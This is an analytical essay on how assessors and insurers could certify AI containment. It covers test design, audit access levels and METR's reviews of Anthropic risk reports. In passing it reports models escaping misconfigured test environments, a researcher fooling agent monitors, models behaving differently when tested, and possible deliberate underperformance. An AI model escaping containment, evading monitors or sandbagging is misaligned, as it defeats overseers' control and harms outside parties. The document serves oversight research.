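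Chugg and colleagues proved that, when the reward comes at the end, a scheme deters bluffing under every stopping strategy only if a weak applicant's average reward is no more than the fee, whenever it stops. The assessor must therefore know about every attempt. If an operator can take the test privately, or with several assessors, and report only the pass, it can again retry for free.

### Mixed evidence and checklists

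A containment standard will usually have several requirements, and these can keep even a carefully priced test from working. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked when a regulator can achieve a perfect outcome, in which every compliant AI provider enters the market and every non-compliant one stays out. The regulator sees only how a provider's systems behave in tests, not how they work inside.

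In the model, a provider pays an entry fee *C* and chooses a license from a menu. Each license is a bet on the test results because it sets how much the provider may earn for each possible result, up to a cap *R*. A provider that expects clean results would choose a license that pays well for them and little for anything else. The certificate in the running example is a simple license that pays $45M for a pass and nothing for a failure.

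A perfect menu is both obedient and feasible. It is obedient if no license on it gives a non-compliant provider an average payoff above *C*, and feasible if every compliant provider has at least one license with an average payoff above *C*. An evidence distribution lists how often a provider's systems produce each possible test result. Singh and colleagues proved that a regulator can always write a perfect menu when the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set, and never can when they do not. The set is convex if every mixture of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its boundary, so that a provider exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant.

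An operator can pass a checklist by randomly mixing two systems that would each fail it. Suppose each test ends with the AI contained, with the AI on the internet, or with a stolen copy of its weights, and the checklist requires each kind of failure to occur in less than 2% of tests. System A lets the AI reach the internet in 3% of tests but never loses the weights. System B loses the weights in 3% of tests but never lets the AI reach the internet. If the operator randomly sends half of the tests to each system, each kind of failure will occur in 1.5% of tests on average, which satisfies both limits.

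No choice of licenses can fix this. A license's average payoff on the mixed evidence is halfway between its average payoffs on A and on B, so if the payoff on the mixture exceeds the fee, the payoff on A or B must too. An honest operator with a single system that fails 1.5% of the time in each way produces evidence that looks exactly like the mixture. Any license that is profitable for this operator is therefore also profitable for at least one violator, so the regulator has to let in a violator or shut out the honest operator.

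The proof in the other direction is geometric. If the non-compliant set is closed and convex, a flat boundary can separate it from any compliant distribution. Rescaling that boundary gives a license that pays, on average, more than the fee for the compliant distribution and no more than the fee for any distribution in the set.

Checklists tend to break the condition because an operator is non-compliant if it fails any item. The non-compliant set is therefore the union of the sets for the separate items, which is usually not convex even if each of those sets is. Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator can instead regulate the convex hull, which means treating every mixture of violations as a violation. In the example, this replaces the two 2% limits with a single 2% limit on both kinds of failure combined. An operator with 1.2% of each meets the original checklist but would have to stay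 out under the new limit because its total is 2.4%.

The alternative is to choose a requirement that already satisfies the condition, such as a limit on an average. An average is awkward for containment because well-sealed environments could make up for an open one, even though an AI needs only one way out. A more natural standard would require every test environment to be secure, but worst-case requirements like this violate the condition.

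The theorem applies to an outside assessor that sees only pooled results. An assessor that could tell which system produced each result could test A and B separately, so mixing them would no longer conceal anything. The model also assumes that providers know their own evidence distributions and maximize expected profit.

Singh and colleagues ran three experiments, none of them on containment. In a simulation, a provider mixed three prohibited distributions equally. A regulator granted a license when it tested the evidence against each distribution separately, but not when it tested against all their mixtures. Another experiment used image classifiers trained to tell land birds from water birds, and the regulator wanted to exclude models that relied on the background of the picture. The compliant model's license grew to the cap of 250, while the non-compliant model never earned back its fee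 of 15.

The last experiment simulated a fairness rule that allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between two groups' rates of favorable predictions. The regulator used a cautious approximation of the gap, which kept violators out but also kept out compliant providers with a true gap of 0.5. Providers took part only if their true gap was about 0.45 or less.

### How many trials are enough

So far the pass rates have been assumptions. In practice, an assessor has to achieve them with a limited number of trials, and serious containment failures are rare.

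If 300 independent trials produce no failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials only about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3/*n*.

But a test requiring 300 clean trials would be hard on strong operators. An operator whose measures failed in exactly 1% of trials would pass only 5% of the time. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 10% rate takes much less evidence than proving that a rate is below 1%. An assessor could instead run 38 trials and allow one failure. Operators with a 1% failure rate would then pass about 94% of the time and those with a 10% rate just under 10% of the time, which is slightly better than the running example requires.

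This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the 1% and 10% in the example are chances of an escape per year, and each trial covers only one run. Suppose an operator runs its AI 10,000 times a year and every run carries the same risk. A 1% chance of an escape per year is then about one in a million per run. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than that, an assessor would need about three million trials without an escape, about twenty times the number of test runs that Anthropic searched in July 2026.

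More trials help only if they are independent. Three hundred runs in the same environment share its network settings, so a single mistake in them affects every run. A run can also end without an escape because the AI never tried an open connection. That result is evidence of how the AI behaved in that run, but it is very little evidence about the barrier.

Assessors can learn more from each trial by deliberately attacking the measures. An expert trying to break out will find an open connection far sooner than ordinary use would reveal it, so weak containment fails more often and assessors need fewer trials. But nobody has a reliable way to convert a failure rate under attack into a chance of escape per year. The insurer would have to use judgment for that step until it had seen enough real losses. Even a well-founded estimate may be wrong if the AI behaves differently when tested, or if the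 operator changes its models or measures afterward.

### When the seal attracts the wrong applicants

Operators may not want an accurate test. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) reports on laboratory markets in which two sellers competed on price and the quality of their products was hidden. Sellers earned more when certification was inaccurate than when it was accurate, because random errors can make similar products look different, which weakens price competition. The gain was modest when quality varied widely and much larger when the products were close in quality. In theory, the result depends on buyers who particularly dislike disappointment, and an insurer that prices each operator separately is a different kind of customer. Still, the experiments suggest that an industry left to design its own test may settle for an inaccurate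 one.

Online trust seals show how badly an easy test can fail. In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known company that certified websites' privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites using data from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated systems gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived, and they installed the programs that sites offered to look for spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe certificate were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

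A certificate should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Here, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the certificate, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The pattern remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when the comparison included only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated check.

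Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, so untrustworthy sites could get the seal without changing much. That explains why the seal conveyed little information, but for certified sites to be worse than average, untrustworthy sites must also have been more likely to apply. They probably had more to gain from the seal, since well-known, reputable sites have other ways to win trust.

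A containment certificate could also attract weak operators rather than strong ones. Suppose an insurer already trusts a well-known strong operator enough to charge it only $10M. A certificate would save that operator $5M, but it would save an unknown weak operator $45M. If applying cost $8M and almost everyone passed, only the weak operator would apply. A fee deters weak operators only when the test is hard for them to pass. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year, which evidently did not deter untrustworthy sites.

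A competing seal, BBBOnLine's privacy program, examined applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 certified sites, or 1%, were untrustworthy. That is too few cases to establish that its sites were better than average, but they showed no sign of the selection problem found at TRUSTe. However, the careful approach was slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the program to new applicants.

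If the TRUSTe seal was a bad sign, visitors should have learned to ignore it and sites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly or never, so a certifier can rely for years on the reputation of its early members. The history fits this explanation, since none of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures use each site's later behavior as a proxy for its earlier behavior, so they show that the membership changed, not that individual sites got worse.

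TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to make changes first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. This objection has some merit, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, and because Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and people could misread a containment certificate in the same way if it covered only some of an operator's systems.

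Later evidence also casts doubt on the rigor of TRUSTe's process. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2015), settled a complaint that the company had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013.

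## The evidence and access an assessor needs

TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves. To do better when certifying containment, an assessor needs a standard precise enough that an operator can fail it, and evidence not selected by the operator. Operators have reasons to limit access, some of them good, so the value of a certificate depends partly on how much the assessor saw.

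### What a containment standard can specify

A standard can list the measures an operator must have, or it can name the attackers those measures must stop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, does both in a well-known scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, describes a company at SL1 as able to keep out amateurs at best. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime groups and malicious insiders, and SL5 is meant to stop a state that has made the company a priority target. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, the report identifies 38 ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. The report also recommends preliminary benchmark systems that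 roughly achieve each level.

Defining a security level by the type of attacker it should stop helps an insurer, which can then ask how likely such an attacker is to try. But the highest levels are hard to test because no ordinary assessor can attack with the full capability of a major intelligence service. For SL5, an assessor would have to check the recommended measures one by one and judge whether they would stop such an attack.

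RAND's levels also cover only the theft of weights. In the 2026 incidents, models reached other companies' systems from inside their own test environments. A standard for containing what an AI does would need separate requirements. It might require staff to check every test environment for outside connections before each run, extend monitoring to contractors' machines, and set a time limit for stopping a run after an alert.

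### What a safety case has to show

An operator can meet every item on a list and still be unsafe if the list missed something. A safety case requires the operator to explain why its measures are enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define safety cases as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that justify the safety of a system. The operator states a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. An assessor can then look for the weakest part of the argument.

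In the running example, a strong operator would have to show that the chance of a serious escape is no more than 1% a year. It might argue that its AI has a 10% chance each year of breaking out of a test environment, and that monitoring would stop nine in ten breakouts before they did serious harm. But if half of the breakout risk lies in contractors' environments that the monitoring does not cover, the operator's own environments contribute 0.5% and the contractors' contribute 5%. The true risk is then 5.5% a year, and the fair premium is $27.5M instead of $5M. Both of the operator's figures may be correct for the machines it had in mind, but it wrongly assumed that those were all the machines.

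Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this structure. Its argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. An appendix describes the sandboxes (isolated environments) in which models run, the monitoring of internal use, and the security of the weights.

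Because the operator writes the argument, it also decides which assumptions to state. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, objected that part of the argument in that earlier Anthropic report depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. METR said Anthropic should have listed this among the assumptions that had to hold.

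### What each kind of access can reveal

Brundage and colleagues classify access to a model by depth. Black-box access lets an assessor send queries and read the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access adds the weights and all internal computation. A separate category, "outside-the-box" access, covers training data, source code, logs and company documents. Most evidence about containment is in this category.

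| Access | What an assessor can learn about containment | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the system | Whether the AI can and will try to break out in the situations tested | The network, the monitoring and any system the operator did not offer |
| Weights and internals | Abilities that ordinary answers do not show | Where and how the operator runs the model |
| Logs and configuration | Which connections were open, what the monitoring covered and what the AI did | Unrecorded events and machines missing from the records |
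| Staff interviews | How staff make decisions in practice, and what worries them | Whatever staff do not know or will not say |
| Internal deployments | The permissions and safeguards of models in use before release | Deployments that the operator does not disclose |

Queries are more informative when the operator also provides a version of the model without its usual safeguards, since a refusal can hide an ability. But knowing which account belongs to the assessor can spoil a test of monitoring, because the operator's response to an alert may not be typical. Another practical problem, which Brundage and colleagues report, is that companies sometimes update a model in the middle of an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their systems are overloaded.

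Deeper access to the model helps an assessor find out whether it is deliberately underperforming. It would not have helped with the misconfigured tests of 2026, because an assessor could not have learned from Claude's weights that the test environments had an open connection to the internet. An assessor could have found the connection in the network settings, even before a model used it. The test records were also good evidence, since Anthropic found its incidents by searching them.

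Interviews might have revealed the problem at OpenAI, where a team had noticed disallowed internet access before the Hugging Face breach, but not at Anthropic, where staff believed that the environments were sealed.

Even accurate evidence can mislead if it covers only part of a company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it. An assessor may examine the best-known product while a riskier internal model runs with wider permissions. The tested settings may differ from those in real use or change after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may guard its public service well but leave its model weights exposed. They therefore want assessors to judge the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

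Access to internal systems also lets an assessor attack the safeguards directly and learn things that queries to the model alone would not reveal. According to a June progress report by METR (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thought current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

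### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence relying parties should place in an audit's findings. The levels do not measure how safe the operator is, so an assessor could conclude with high assurance that an operator's safeguards are poor. The paper's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length and main access | What an assessor can detect | What it cannot rule out | Rough cost |
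|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; gray-box access, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of results, gaps between policy and practice | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed systems | $1M or more |
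| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and any large undisclosed training run | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

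At AAL-1, an assessor of containment might report that, in three weeks, it found no way out of the environment it was shown. At AAL-2, it could add that it had examined a sample of other environments and confirmed that staff followed the company's procedures there. It could claim to know about nearly all the environments only at AAL-3.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, if companies and assessors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon.

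All of these prices are small next to the $45M a year that a certificate saves in the running example, so they do little to deter weak operators. By the rule from drug trials, an operator asked to pay $600,000 for a chance to save $45M will stay away only if its chance of passing is below about 1.3%. At AAL-1, assessors take most of what a company tells them at face value, so an operator willing to lie would surely pass more often than that. An insurer that gave the full discount for an AAL-1 certificate would need another way to keep weak operators out, such as a forfeitable deposit.

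AAL-2 is better suited to catching honest mistakes. Assessors at this level rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they might find an open connection that nobody at the company knew about. But if one of forty test environments has an open connection, an assessor who checks ten at random has a one-in-four chance of checking that one.

In early 2026, few assessments had reached even AAL-1, the lowest level, and none had gone higher. Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, from October 2025, among the earliest to reach it. They found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few could test models before release, but rarely more than a few weeks before.

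### What outside reviewers saw in 2025 and 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the most complete public record of what an outsider can do with a company's private safety argument. Most concern whether a model might sabotage its developer's work or greatly speed up research. They also touch on monitoring and other safeguards, but they are not audits of containment.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. METR's March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered five redacted passages. Anthropic had removed four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage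 could have been released with little harm.

This kind of check could be very valuable to an operator that has good reasons for secrecy. In the earlier example of redacted reports, an assessor that read the missing section on monitoring and vouched for it would save a strong operator up to $30M a year.

METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report. After Anthropic revised it, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Some of the private answers were reassuring. An automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but people at Anthropic had checked those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. But Anthropic also admitted that its experiment on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed was flawed in its method. The model had probably done worse than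 reported, which made METR slightly less concerned about that ability but slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about the tests of the model's alignment, because a model that can recognize a test may behave differently in real use. It also noted that Anthropic was monitoring only 10% of the use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and recommended raising that to nearly 100%. A monitor that reads one in ten sessions, chosen at random, will miss at least nine in ten of the breakouts that happen within a single session. An operator that relied on such a monitor could not make the safety case in the running example.

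METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the operator can notice incidents. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic later disclosed had happened in January, before the review began. METR was judging a written argument and was not asked to search millions of test records.

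A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion and reject the evidence for it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development (R&D). Its main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The most skeptical answer available was "unlikely", which meant any probability below 50%. Five employees at first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but METR learned privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. It accepted the conclusion anyway,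 because its own tests and months of public use suggested that the model was not capable enough.

Other reviews have relied heavily on the company's own statements. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning. Its main evidence was scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all provided by Anthropic. Anthropic could also edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Such answers are useful evidence if the company is honest, but a dishonest company could give the same ones.

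Access has since improved, though unevenly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies. METR then spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

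That project lasted as long as an AAL-2 audit and included similar interviews, but it addressed a single question, and METR did not have full access to the systems. The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing.

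The extra access affected what METR could conclude. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

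Two weeks earlier, METR had published a much lighter review of another section of the same report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication. An insurer that knew only that METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk report could not tell which kind of review it was relying on. A certificate therefore has to state both what the assessor saw and what it concluded.

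### Checking without full disclosure

Operators worry that assessors will leak what they see. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the know-how behind an AI system and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. An assessor with broad access will have many such conversations and see many such screens.

The simplest protection is to keep the secrets on the operator's premises. Assessors can work there on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements with penalties for leaks. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential data but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. An operator can also divide the work so that no assessor sees everything, but this makes abstraction errors more likely unless a lead assessor can combine the findings.

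Trusted hardware lets an operator and an assessor keep secrets from each other. Some processors have an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The two sides first agree on the testing software. When the enclave loads it, the processor computes a short code from the software and signs the code with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides check the signature and compare the code with the one they expect, a step called attestation. The operator then sends in its model and the assessor sends in its test questions, both encrypted, and only the agreed results come out. The operator never sees the questions, so it cannot train its model to answer them.

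Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, from the software group OpenMined, on Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small models that were not in commercial use. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that running an enclave in the H100's confidential mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7% and barely slowed the largest models. Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and design.

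Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for much of that trust, because they let an operator prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. An operator could publish a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights and later prove that the model with those weights gave particular answers to particular questions. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights, but producing it is slow. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had correctly computed its output. At that rate, proving a single output from each of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July 2026 would take about four years on the same hardware, and the largest models would take much longer.

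Both methods apply only to computers that the operator includes. To look for others, an assessor can compare the operator's total computing power with what its declared work would use. An operator with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could perform the 10^26 operations in SB 53's threshold in about a month. If the assessor can account for all but 5,000 of the chips, a secret training run of that size on those 5,000 would take about 19 months. But running an existing model takes far less computing power, so those chips could host many undeclared copies, any of which might escape.

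Even complete records of what ran and where would not show that anyone had chosen the right test. An attestation confirms that the software matches the version both sides approved, even if that version has a fault. In June 2026, an attestation could have shown that Anthropic's test environments were running exactly the software the company and Irregular expected, while the connection to the internet stayed open. To discover the fault, someone had to try to reach the internet from inside.

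## How much of the result to publish

After judging an operator's containment, an assessor could publish a single word, a grade or the full report. Assessors sell information, but one without competitors can earn more by publishing less than security allows. Even an assessor that only wants to inform the public may do better with a few broad grades than with exact scores.

### The profit in a vague certificate

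*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a monopoly certifier may do best to reveal only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and that it can still keep a large share of the gains. The earlier unraveling example, with five equally common levels of containment, shows why. Suppose operators know their own levels but cannot prove them, and outsiders pay an operator one unit for each level they expect it to have. A single assessor can discover any operator's level at no cost and charges every applicant the same fee.

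| What the assessor publishes | Who applies at the most profitable fee | Fee | Income per operator in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact level | Levels 3 to 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Pass at level 4 or above | Levels 4 and 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Pass at level 3 or above | Levels 3 to 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Pass at level 2 or above | Levels 2 to 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

With a pass mark of 4, certified operators average 4.5 and the rest average 2, so a certificate is worth 2.5. With a pass mark of 2, the averages are 3.5 and 1, so a certificate is still worth 2.5, but twice as many operators buy one. Publishing exact levels earns the certifier less because the fee can't exceed what a certificate is worth to the weakest customer, and an operator at level 3 gains only 1.5 by showing that it isn't at level 1 or 2.

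With the lowest pass mark, operators gain nothing from being better. An excellent operator receives 3.5, pays 2.5 and keeps 1, which is what the worst operator gets without applying.

This outcome depends on several assumptions, including that outsiders expect every operator above the minimum to apply. If they expected hardly anyone to apply, they would value an uncertified operator at about 3, and nobody would pay 2.5 for a certificate that raised that value to only 3.5.

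Another is the flat fee. An assessor that charged nothing for a level 1 certificate, 1 for level 2 and so on up to 4 for level 5 would also earn 2.0 per operator, while publishing everything. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) proves a general version of this. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, US reformers wanted rating agencies to charge flat fees in advance, so that the agencies would not profit from giving better ratings. The paper shows that flat fees lead a profit-maximizing certifier to publish less, though without reducing trade or profits. With containment, the missing information still matters, because an insurer needs it to reward operators that invest.

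Lizzeri's operators also know their own quality. An operator that did not know its level would pay up to 2 in advance for a test that revealed it exactly, if outsiders assumed the worst of anyone without a result. The assessor would then lose nothing by revealing everything. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) reaches this conclusion for a certifier that can count on outsiders to assume the worst. It recommends a fully revealing test, with a high fee for taking it and no fee for disclosing the score.

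Finally, the running example treats quality as fixed. An assessor that sorted operators perfectly could charge a strong one up to $45M, the whole saving on its premium. With $20M for containment and a $5M premium, that operator would pay $70M in total, compared with $50M for a weak operator. Operators that expected this would not invest in containment, so to get them to invest, the assessor would have to commit in advance to a fee below $25M. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* (Albano and Lizzeri, 1997) studies a monopoly certifier whose customers choose their quality. The certifier publishes noisy signals, and quality stays below the level that full information would produce, although the market works better than it would without a certifier.

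Competition can undermine the monopolist's scheme. If a rival offered to publish exact levels for a fee of 1, a level 5 operator would keep 4 instead of 1, and operators at levels 3 and 4 would also gain by switching. The old certificate would then cover only level 2 operators. Lizzeri found that competition can, but need not, lead to full revelation in this way. Assessors may also compete by being lenient.

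### Faults that only a test can find

An assessor can publish both what the operator already knows and what nobody knew before the examination. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) separates these two kinds of information. In its model, a product's quality is either high or low, and the seller knows only the probability *θ* that it is high. A monopoly certifier can screen sellers by getting them to reveal *θ* through the certificate they choose, and it can also test the product.

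A certifier can screen sellers without testing them. In their main example, buyers who believe quality is high with probability *θ* will pay *θ*² for the quantity the seller offers. The certifier sells the same empty certificate at every price from 0 to 1, and buyers can see what each seller paid. A seller with a *θ* of 0.8 pays 0.64 for the certificate. Buyers infer the 0.8 and pay the seller 0.64, so the seller breaks even. No seller gains by choosing a different price.

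If *θ* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, trade creates an average value of 1/4 without certification, 1/3 with screening and 1/2 if everyone learns the true quality. The certifier collects the whole 1/3 and, in this example, does best by running no tests. Testing would create more value, but an informative test is worth most to sellers who expect to do well. If the certifier offers such a test to weaker sellers, it has to give stronger sellers a better deal to keep them from choosing it too.

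Celik and Strausz proved that a profit-maximizing monopoly certifier reveals everything sellers know but restricts the new information it gathers. They conclude that regulators should encourage certifiers to gather more. The operators in the misconfigured tests of 2026 did not know about the open connections, so no menu of certificates could have drawn that information out of them. A containment standard should therefore specify how much testing an assessor has to do.

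### Who sets the pass mark

Operators that design their own test will also tend to choose a simple, lenient one. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who does not yet know its quality, chooses a test in private and may hide the result. Tests sometimes produce no usable result, so a seller can hide bad news by claiming that this happened, as in Dye's model.

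DeMarzo and colleagues proved that the seller chooses the test after which a product with no disclosed result is worth least on average. Suppose buyers expect test A and pay 40 when a seller discloses nothing, but products whose sellers disclosed nothing after test B would be worth only 30 on average. A seller could secretly take test B, disclose any good result and still collect 40 by withholding a bad one. Every seller would do the same, so buyers could not go on expecting test A.

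The value of publishing nothing depends only on the results that sellers hide. Dividing the good results into finer grades does not change this value, so sellers have no reason to pay for more than a pass or a fail. They set the pass mark equal to the value of publishing nothing. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and one test in nine gives no result, the pass mark is 25. If only one in a hundred gives no result, it drops to about 9. As tests become fully reliable, the pass mark approaches the bottom of the scale, much as in Lizzeri's model.

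With a mark of 25, sellers who pass average 62.5 and everyone else averages 25. A seller who scores 30 therefore sells for 62.5, although its quality is much closer to that of the sellers who failed. A social planner who wanted prices to match quality as closely as possible would set the mark halfway between the two resulting prices, at about 54. When tests are costly, a somewhat higher mark also saves money, because fewer sellers take the test. In the model, overrating and underrating are equally bad. For people outside an AI company, overrated containment is worse, which is a reason to set the mark even higher.

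### What operators gain by improving

The form of the published result also determines which improvements save an operator money. Suppose operators are equally likely to have a 10%, 5%, 2% or 1% chance each year of an escape that causes $500M in losses. The insurer sees only what the assessor publishes and charges each operator the average expected loss of its category. The three grades in the table are 10%, 5%, and 2% or less, and an operator passes if its risk is 2% or less.

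| Improvement in the yearly chance of escape | Harm prevented | Saving with exact results | Saving with three grades | Saving with pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 5% | $25M | $25M | $25M | none |
| From 5% to 2% | $15M | $15M | $17.5M | $30M |
| From 2% to 1% | $5M | $5M | none | none |

If exact results are published, an operator that lowers its risk saves as much on its premium as the harm it prevents. Under pass/fail, an operator at 5% risk would spend up to $30M to prevent $15M of harm, while an operator at 10% would save nothing by halving its risk. Operators at 1% could let their risk rise to 2% and keep the certificate, and if they all did, the premium for certified operators would rise from $7.5M to $10M. Pass/fail does no damage in the running example only because the example has just two kinds of operator, with the pass mark between them.

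Finer grades can also encourage wasteful spending. In *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026), people have fixed qualities and spend money only to win a better label. As in Spence's model, each label has to cost enough to deter imitators, so every added label makes the ones above it more expensive. Whitmeyer proved that giving a small group at the bottom the same label saves more than the lost information is worth. The argument applies to operators that spend money on paperwork to get a better grade, but less to those that spend it on closing open connections.

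### Broad grades and the number of applicants

When certification is voluntary, an operator with middling containment may refuse to be assessed if the certifier would publish its exact score. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) show in *Coarse Grades* that broad grades can therefore give the public more information, even if the certifier isn't seeking profit.

In their simplest case, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each seller knows their own. Suppose applying costs a seller the equivalent of 40 points. With exact scores, only sellers above 80 apply, because a seller at 80 nets 40 by applying and would be valued at 40, the average of everyone below 80, without applying. With a pass mark of 50, the top half applies, because passing raises a seller's valuation from 25 to 75, which is more than the cost of applying. Buyers learn less about the best sellers but much more about the middle,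 and the average squared error of buyers' estimates falls by about half.

A mixed scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honors grading, gives a plain pass to sellers between 40 and 80 and exact scores to those above 80. This halves the error again.

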